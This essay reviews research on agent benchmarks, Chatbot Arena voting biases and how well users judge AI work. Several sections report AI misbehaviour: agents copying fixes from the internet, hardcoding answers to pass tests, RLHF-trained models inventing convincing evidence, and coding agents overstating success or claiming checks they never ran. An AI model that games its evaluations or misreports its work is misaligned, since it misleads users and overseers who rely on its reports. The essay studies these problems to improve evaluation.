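Gundlach, Brown and colleagues make the broadest case for scaffolds, using HAL's data on 18 models. They found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the model did. In some cases, a scaffold built for a benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They caution that such scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, so a user with different work may not see the same saving. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

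In HAL's own report, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) analyzed 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. They present the difference in cost as an effect of the scaffold, but the two agents also ran different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Giving the same agent more reasoning effort left its accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

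Some of these gains are larger than any effect of a rules file or skill described so far, but they don't support choosing a scaffold because it has more steps or a higher leaderboard rank. As with skills, users still have to find out how a scaffold performs with their own model, kind of task and budget.

### How a score rises without better work

Unlike stars, leaderboards measure outcomes, but developers want to be at the top of them and can raise their scores in several ways without building a better agent. The simplest is to run the agent many times and publish the best result. Given how much pass rates varied between Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, publishing the best of ten would add about one to three points, enough to change an agent's rank on a crowded leaderboard.

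Developers can also tune an agent to the tasks it will be scored on. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers could do this unintentionally, because many agent benchmarks had no adequate set of hidden tasks. After paying for runs on HAL, Kapoor and colleagues later discovered that one scaffold for TAU-bench, an airline customer-service benchmark, gave the model worked examples taken from the benchmark's own tasks. They withdrew the results.

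An agent can also look up the answer while it works. Many programming benchmarks use problems that real projects have already solved, so the solution may be on the internet or in the project's saved history. According to gmagazine, the company Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen much further if the model had needed every fix it retrieved, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those problems itself. Some of the drop may also come from losing access to legitimate documentation. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on that benchmark, 20.7 points.

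Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, cites a gap of 21.5 points for another model, GLM-5.2, and adds that copying an answer takes few tokens. A model that copies therefore looks cheaper and more capable than it will be on a user's own project, where there is no answer to copy.

Some submissions have gone further than exploiting loopholes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes one agent whose program contained encrypted solutions and another whose setup gave it each task's tests, which its developers called an accident. A third began by writing itself an AGENTS.md file, and in several runs it copied a solution from the internet into that file. Terminal-Bench removed the first two entries and rescored the third's affected runs as failures. It now requires a full log of every successful run and has a model check the logs for cheating.

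Weak checks can make scores too high or too low. On CORE-Bench and a scientific programming benchmark, HAL's log analysis found agents writing plausible answers straight into their code to pass the tests. On the airline benchmark, HAL ran nine models both in a scaffold written for the benchmark and in its own general-purpose one, and the general scaffold trailed by 13 points on tasks that involved the airline's database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that a grading fault had made the general scaffold look worse, because the scoring program ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way. The general scaffold often ended conversations differently, so the program graded only about half of its attempts, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

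When Liu graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which made the two scaffolds equal overall. Much of the increase came from tasks that an agent passes as long as it leaves the database unchanged, even by doing nothing. On tasks that required changing the database, the general scaffold's accuracy still rose from 28% to 33%, and the logs showed that it had made the required changes. HAL's finding that specialized scaffolds beat general ones also rests on two other benchmarks, which this error did not affect.

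The same audit found that HAL had counted some model calls twice. Reported token use was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so some agents looked twice as expensive as they were. Double counting can't explain the hundredfold savings in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, but it could explain smaller ones. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but by early November 2026 they had not recalculated the figures.

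Benchmark errors distort a ranking less when they affect all agents alike. *Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.958). In Liu's audit, where the fault depended on how a scaffold ended its conversations, grading every attempt reversed 48 of 351 pairwise comparisons between runs. A ranking of scaffolds is most vulnerable to errors that depend on a scaffold's behavior, because scaffolds differ in how they end, log and pace their work.

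### Reliability as a separate measure

Even a correct score is an average, and most leaderboards do not show whether an agent would solve the same task again. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy leaves out six aspects of performance, and use CORE-Bench to show what remains to be studied once agents solve nearly every task. Rabanser and colleagues measured several such aspects and found, as noted earlier, that reliability has improved less than accuracy.

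Their measure of consistency starts from p, the share of repeated runs in which an agent solves a given task:

consistency on one task = (2p − 1)²

An agent that solves a task in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64 for consistency on that task, and one that solves it half the time scores 0. The agent's overall consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that fails every time scores 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. So a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on that task, although most users would call that progress. This may account for part of the slow improvement in the researchers' overall score. The measure also differs from pass^k, which counts only repeated success.

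Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can try more approaches to a problem. Costs also varied considerably between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents by making tools fail at random, altering the format of data, and having a model rephrase each request in five ways without changing its meaning. Most agents handled the technical faults well, but several did noticeably worse when only the wording changed. A prompt that works for the person who shares it may therefore fail for someone who describes the same job in other words.

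Each agent then rated its confidence in its finished work. Recent models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate than earlier models' was. But on GAIA, newer agents are no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the newest are worse. A user who checks only the work an agent is unsure about will still miss many of its mistakes.

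Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Liu's corrected comparison fixed the grading but kept the original tasks, which is a reason not to read much into the exact tie. Rabanser's study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, so it can't show whether planning and review make an agent more reliable.

The same method could test whether Superpowers makes the agent disciplined, which is what its users praise most often. Running each task five times with the plugin and five times without would show whether success and cost vary less with it. Rephrasing the requests would show whether the questions the plugin asks at the start make up for a badly worded prompt. No one seems to have published such a test for Superpowers or any other popular workflow plugin.

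## Chatbot Arena: what thousands of votes reward

Unlike the agent leaderboards, Chatbot Arena ranks models by what people prefer. The site opened in 2023 under the research organization LMSYS, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote.

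Chatbot Arena is probably the largest public record of ordinary users choosing between AI outputs, with about two million votes by early 2025. Visitors compare models, so their votes can't show whether popular prompts or skills work. But unlike marketplace users, they see no star count, author's name or chart position, so if they favor answers that look impressive, they aren't just following the crowd.

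### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor measure because it depends on the opponents the model happened to face. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates a rating for every competitor from the results of paired comparisons. On Arena's scale, the ratings determine the chance that model A wins a vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

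If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, A should win about 64% of the time. A 20-point lead corresponds to 53%, which few users would notice, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes.

The ratings only measure how models compare with each other. In its analysis of Arena's data, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out votes for "both are bad". A model could therefore earn a high rating on questions that neither model answered well, as long as voters preferred its answers.

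### Length and formatting

In August 2024, the site's operators looked into why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, when many users' experience suggested otherwise. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a method called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation: their length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the calculation becomes:

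log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference

length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens count for 0.33 if the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 500 and 520. γ is estimated together with the models' strengths. If γ is positive, longer answers tend to win even when the models are equally strong, and a model that always writes long answers no longer gets credit for that advantage.

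Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, so GPT-4o mini had apparently owed part of its high rank to its style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of Arena's search models, estimated a coefficient of 0.334 for answer length. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual in such regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 58% of votes between otherwise equal models, equivalent to a lead of nearly 60 rating points.

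Style control can also correct too much. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes the answer longer and may make it better. Style control would then attribute some of the improvement to length. It can correct too little as well, because it covers only the features someone thought to include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds.

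Arena uses the same technique for other biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began an experiment in March 2026 that turns some ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. In these comparisons, voters favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. The ratings now adjust for both biases.

### A version of Llama 4 made for voters

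In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the site, according to the announcement reproduced by Willison. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta released a different version to the public. That version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder (2025).

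LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder observed that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the entry experimental. But Meta had not explained that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

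The drop of 30 places may overstate the gap between the two versions, since many of the models are separated by small differences in score. Nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between the versions. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of a configuration in the site's record, because both versions were Llama 4 Maverick and the visible difference was in how they answered. Tuning a model for voters can evidently raise its rank a great deal, but the votes can't show whether the experimental version was more or less accurate.

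### Publishing the best of several versions

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. A company could see how each version scored, release the one it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

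Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, as with publishing the best of several benchmark runs. Suppose a company enters ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1200, and each copy's measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 1215. With 27 copies, it can expect about 1220.

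Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out. But a company that can choose which score to publish can take advantage of that noise by publishing the higher one.

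New votes remove this kind of inflation, because from then on the chosen copy is no luckier than any other. LMArena estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect then shrinks to zero. Singh and colleagues report much higher figures from a simulation: about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text, and about 100 points from ten versions in a summary. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

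A company gains more if its versions really differ. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 22 points, and the highest is on average 34 points above the mean. About 28 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and about seven are luck that later votes will remove. Cohere's researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

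LMArena regards this second kind of gain as legitimate because a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. It argues that any sizable gain must come from a substantial improvement, but that is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement. More votes would probably not have exposed the experimental Maverick, since voters apparently liked its answers. Willison was also disappointed that LMArena's first response stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This doesn't address the complaint that a company can test dozens of versions before deciding which to release.

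### Who gets the data

Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site distributed its data. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. Companies received more of visitors' prompts if they had more models on the site or if the site showed their models more often. Those prompts help predict future ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

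To estimate how much a company could gain from Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of it. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% from the first copy to the last. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions did not improve. It was 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

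LMArena correctly replied that a language model, not human voters, judged the answers in this experiment. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's rating on the site would rise by anything like 112%. It does show that training can make a model's answers more appealing to a judge without making the model better at exam questions. The more appealing answers might still explain things better or follow the request more closely, which MMLU doesn't measure.

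The two sides' figures for open models conflict less than they seem to. LMArena put open models' share at 40.9% and criticized a figure of 8.8%, which left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that any company could submit as many versions for private testing as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more.

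Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions privately. If a company releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. A company that lists a model before its general release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules would prevent a repeat of the Maverick case, but companies can still select the version voters like best.

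### Citations that don't support the claim

The site's search section offers a clearer test of whether voters reward the appearance of reliability. Its models search the web and add links to their answers. Between March and May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on 13 such models from visitors in 136 countries. Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209.

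The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the answers. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split the answers into claims, compare each claim with the page it cited, and classify the citation as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. They added the number of each kind to the regression. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have rewarded both about equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

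A voter can see at once that an answer has eight links, but has to open and read eight pages to learn that three of them don't support the answer. Similarly, people could see the layout of slides made with popular skills immediately, but couldn't notice a missing figure as quickly.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers have room for more citations of both kinds, and voters may have partly liked the extra content. Some "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic or supported a slightly different claim. An experiment could settle this by showing voters the same answer with good links, bad links or no links.

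### What the votes get right

However, the site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. In a check of 100 search conversations, three experts chose the same answer as the user 68% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 50% for random votes. Some disagreement is reasonable, because only the user knows what they wanted. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has an interest in the matter, disagreed with 52% of 500 votes from the leaderboard.

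Voters' preference for longer answers was weaker on requests to look up a fact, where the coefficient for length was less than half as large as on search questions in general. Voters were also less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. In the examples, its articles were often too broad for the question or, for sports news, out of date.

In one experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text section both with and without web search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well over 544 votes, but on factual questions voters preferred the version that could search (p = 0.012). Voters couldn't have been counting links, so they were probably responding to the more precise information. This is modest evidence, because the researchers compared eight kinds of question, and chance would produce at least one result that strong about 9% of the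 time.

Arena argues that good formatting and prose are part of communicating well, and that the real concern is a stylish answer that hides errors. An answer is of little use if its reader can't follow it, even if every sentence is true. A rating that removed all effect of style would therefore undervalue a model that explains things clearly.

In July 2026, Arena began checking for the errors directly. Its system extracted more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons, and search agents estimated how likely each claim was to be true. By their estimates, about 87% of the claims in the text section and 89% in the search section were true. Across models, voters' preference correlated positively but weakly with factual accuracy, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". No other case comes as close to measuring how popularity correlates with quality, but this one covers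 models rather than prompts, skills or scaffolds, and accuracy is only one part of quality.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when Arena gave more weight to accuracy. This would happen with any two weakly related measures, because the leaders on one seldom lead on the other. Accuracy alone would be a bad standard too, since a model that declines to answer makes no false claims. Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes with accuracy, which has a default weight of 25%. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, visitors have to turn this on in the filters, so the ranking they see first still leaves accuracy out.

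### Agents at work

For agents, Arena introduced a different method in June 2026. People bring their own tasks, such as writing code or analyzing files, and the site assigns a model to each session at random. It then records what happens instead of asking the user to compare two answers. As Arena explains, random assignment makes it possible to estimate the effect of each model:

net improvement = average outcome with the model − average outcome with a baseline mix of models

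Arena calculates this separately for several signals and averages the results. The first version used five: whether the user marked the task a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent followed the user's corrections, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. The first three rely on the user's reactions, while the last two can detect problems the user never noticed.

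In late 2026, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting with a net improvement of 20.35% and a median cost of $6.17 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved 13.72% for $0.75, about two-thirds of the improvement for an eighth of the price. Arena's programming ranking, the *Coding Index* (2026), covered more than a million sessions by 22 November. Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 107 points.

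Even measurements of behavior can reward the wrong thing. The signal for corrections originally counted only how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. According to Arena, an agent that made many mistakes had many chances to score, while one that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 and replaced the signal for failed commands in October for a similar reason.

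Signals based on users' reactions also miss what Arena calls "bluffing", when an agent presents unfinished work as complete. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index that looks for such failures in the records of 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It found that even leading models sometimes reported checks they had never run.

Arena's method could also test configurations, because it treats the system prompt, the tools and the scaffold as parts of an agent that can be assigned at random. So far, its main agent ranking has compared only models. If Arena gave a popular skill to a random half of suitable sessions, it could measure the skill's effect on real work with a user present, which the tests of Superpowers and the Karpathy guidelines could not do. In a separate test of 21 combinations of model and scaffold, Arena found that the scaffold could change the cost significantly even when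 success rates were similar, as Vats and Golev had found.

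## Can users tell when an agent has helped or succeeded?

Arena's agent ranking records what happens during a session, but users' recommendations depend on what they believe afterwards. Someone who tells a colleague that a skill saves an hour a day is usually passing on an impression. METR has tested how accurate such impressions are for AI tools in general.

### Slower, but sure of being faster

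*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 136 of the tasks to allow AI and 110 to forbid it. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

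Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The 19% comes from the developers' own time reports, adjusted for task difficulty. They had logged every task themselves and still drew the wrong conclusion from the total. They knew their work well, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 both with and without AI. But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long a task done with AI would have taken without it.

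Each developer did only about eight tasks with AI and seven without. If task times typically vary by a factor of two, about three in ten developers would have faster average times with AI even if it truly slowed them down by 19%. This chance variation would have made AI look too fast to some developers and too slow to others. But on average the developers believed AI had sped them up, so pooling their recommendations would not have corrected the error.

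Screen recordings suggest where the impression came from. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the output. Some said the work took less effort. Easier work may well feel quicker, though the trial did not test this.

Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that AI had little to add. The result does not rule out large time savings on small or unfamiliar projects.

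### A second experiment with newer tools

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

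METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

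METR therefore believes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt their expectations. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)*, an independent reanalysis, estimates a 20% speedup under assumptions chosen to favor a large one.

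In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, whereas the most favorable end of the returning developers' interval corresponds to 1.6 times. The survey covered different people and newer tools, so both figures could be right. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. No known trial has compared users' estimates with measured results for the agents of late 2026.

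Using AI at all is a much bigger change than adding a rules file. If experienced developers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect, a user's impression that a skill saves 10% of their time is weak evidence that it does.

### Training a model to win approval

Users also have to judge whether the work is correct, and a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) showed this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a model to produce outputs people rate highly. Because people can't rate every output, training usually relies on an automatic substitute for their ratings.

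Wen and colleagues used three substitutes. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about the passages, and another imitated Chatbot Arena votes. The third, used for programs, rewarded the model if its code passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This resembled how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers saw the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

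| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. After training, the readers caught fewer than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than random guessing.

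Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent and included invented evidence that readers found believable. Wrong programs from before training usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from after training could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One of these later programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. An earlier program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily see its error because the code was better organized. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

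These were small models by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time. When Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness instead, the model misled people much less, which suggests that the imperfect training signal was the cause.

### Longer and more confident explanations

A prompt can change how sure a model's answer sounds without training the model. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, based only on the model's explanation. The questions were hard enough that most participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge.

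One experiment varied the explanation's length and opening words. People were most confident when it began "I am sure", less confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when it began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Long explanations made people more confident but no better at judging. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out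 useful information the models had about their own errors.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence improved people's judgments. A prompt that makes a model express uncertainty when its internal confidence is low would help users but make some answers less impressive. An instruction to always sound certain would have the opposite effect.

### Choosing instructions by reading them

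The most careful users read a skill before installing it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can judge instructions by reading them. They used several language models to write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 math and trivia questions. The 126 participants first chose the plan they thought would help more, then answered the question using one of the two, assigned at random. An agent running GPT-4o also followed every plan.

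On 52% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions, most people preferred the plan that helped people more. On 55% and 49%, respectively, they preferred the plan that helped the agent more. All four figures are close to the 50% expected from random choice. The agent figures are especially relevant here because choosing a skill also means choosing written instructions for an agent to follow.

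The comparison probably somewhat understates how well people can judge which plan helps them. Participants used each plan only about seven times on average, which is too few to reliably identify the better of two similar plans, and any wrong labels pull the agreement toward 50%. But participants did no better with the plan they had personally preferred than with the other one.

People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question, but those features did little to predict which plan worked better. In one math example, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over one that led to the right answer, perhaps because the correct plan ended with an unnecessary instruction to round. In another case, a plan told people to look for a director's "biggest box office hit", and several searched for that phrase and landed on the wrong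 page. A problem like that is hard to foresee without trying the plan.

### Watching an agent work

Agents display plans, progress messages and summaries partly so that users can check the agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of how well this works in Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

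In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once and could read the agent's full action log. They ended up with the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task in a "reasonable" way. Users of planning plugins also see a reasonable process, which shows that the agent chose sensible steps but not that it carried them out correctly.

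For the third study, the researchers built a display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Users would probably still have praised the display, since they could feel the extra speed and confidence.

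In *Plan-Then-Execute (2025)*, users who took part in an agent's planning and execution corrected some of its mistakes but sometimes made good plans worse. Taking part also did not make their trust better match the agent's performance. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners (2025)* found that a model's explanations helped people evaluate its plans more accurately but had little effect on trust. Letting the model revise a plan seemed to raise trust without making people's evaluations more accurate.

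Many users don't check much. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described trying a few functions of a finished program and moving on without reading the code, and another stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. This is often sensible, because checking takes time and some tasks matter little. But a user who has stopped checking can't report how often the agent fails.

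### When the agent reports success

Users who don't follow the work rely on the agent's final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with records of what the agents had done. The reports came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions. At least one false or unsupported claim appeared in 162 reports (37%), and 57 contained three or more.

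This doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks failed, because a typical report made about six checkable claims and some of the errors were minor, such as a wrong count of files. Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, for example by saying that everything was finished or that a feature worked. Clearing up a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time, though half of the cases took less than six minutes.

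Nobody seems to have measured what share of false reports users catch. Session records can't show it because they reveal only the errors that someone objected to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users (2026)*, which analyzed 20,574 real sessions, notes that developers fix some mistakes without mentioning them to the agent. Developers miss other mistakes, which also leave no trace in the conversation.

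On benchmarks, where a program can check the outcome, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure (2026)* found false-success rates of 13% to 89%, depending on the model. Model judges often missed these failures because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. On one customer-service benchmark, the rate was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44 to 52% in the other settings. The settings involved different tasks, so verification may not explain the whole difference.

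A second model can help if it sees the full record as well as the report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence prompt to find unfaithful claims in each report. It found 60% of them, and about a fifth of the claims it flagged were false alarms. A version that checked for the error types the researchers had identified found 87%, with fewer false alarms. Few people are likely to run such a check before recommending a plugin.

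### Do satisfied users have working code?

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected star ratings from people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in their own work. Users rated only about 5% of the study's 36,000 sessions.

Ratings were slightly higher in sessions where the agent pushed code, or sent it to the shared project. The correlation was 0.12, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in ratings. Pushing code is a rough measure of success, because people also push faulty code and use agents for work that doesn't involve pushing code.

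In a randomized comparison, user satisfaction was 3.1% higher when the agent showed the user a task list and updated it as it worked. Some of this increase may reflect better work, since agents without the list were about 13% more likely to misunderstand the user. Changing the model had a larger effect. Users rated agents running Claude Sonnet 4 about 8% higher than agents running GPT-5, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks.

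Chen and colleagues also checked, for two pairs of models, whether the models' ratings differed most on the kinds of task where their benchmark scores differed most. The correlation was 0.66 for one pair and −0.18 for the other. With only seven kinds of task, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.66 about one time in nine. Some disagreement between ratings and benchmarks is reasonable, because benchmarks test agents working alone. A user may rightly prefer an agent that communicates well to one that solves slightly more tasks without help.

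*TOM-SWE (2025)* found a much closer relationship, with a correlation of 0.74 between satisfaction and whether the agent had solved the task, but the satisfied users were apparently language models playing users, so the result is weak evidence about people. Even these users gave some failed runs high marks. In the 44 cases that the researchers read, the users valued qualities such as systematic investigation and were not misled about the outcome. No known study has compared real users' ratings of an agent with the results of hidden tests of the same work.

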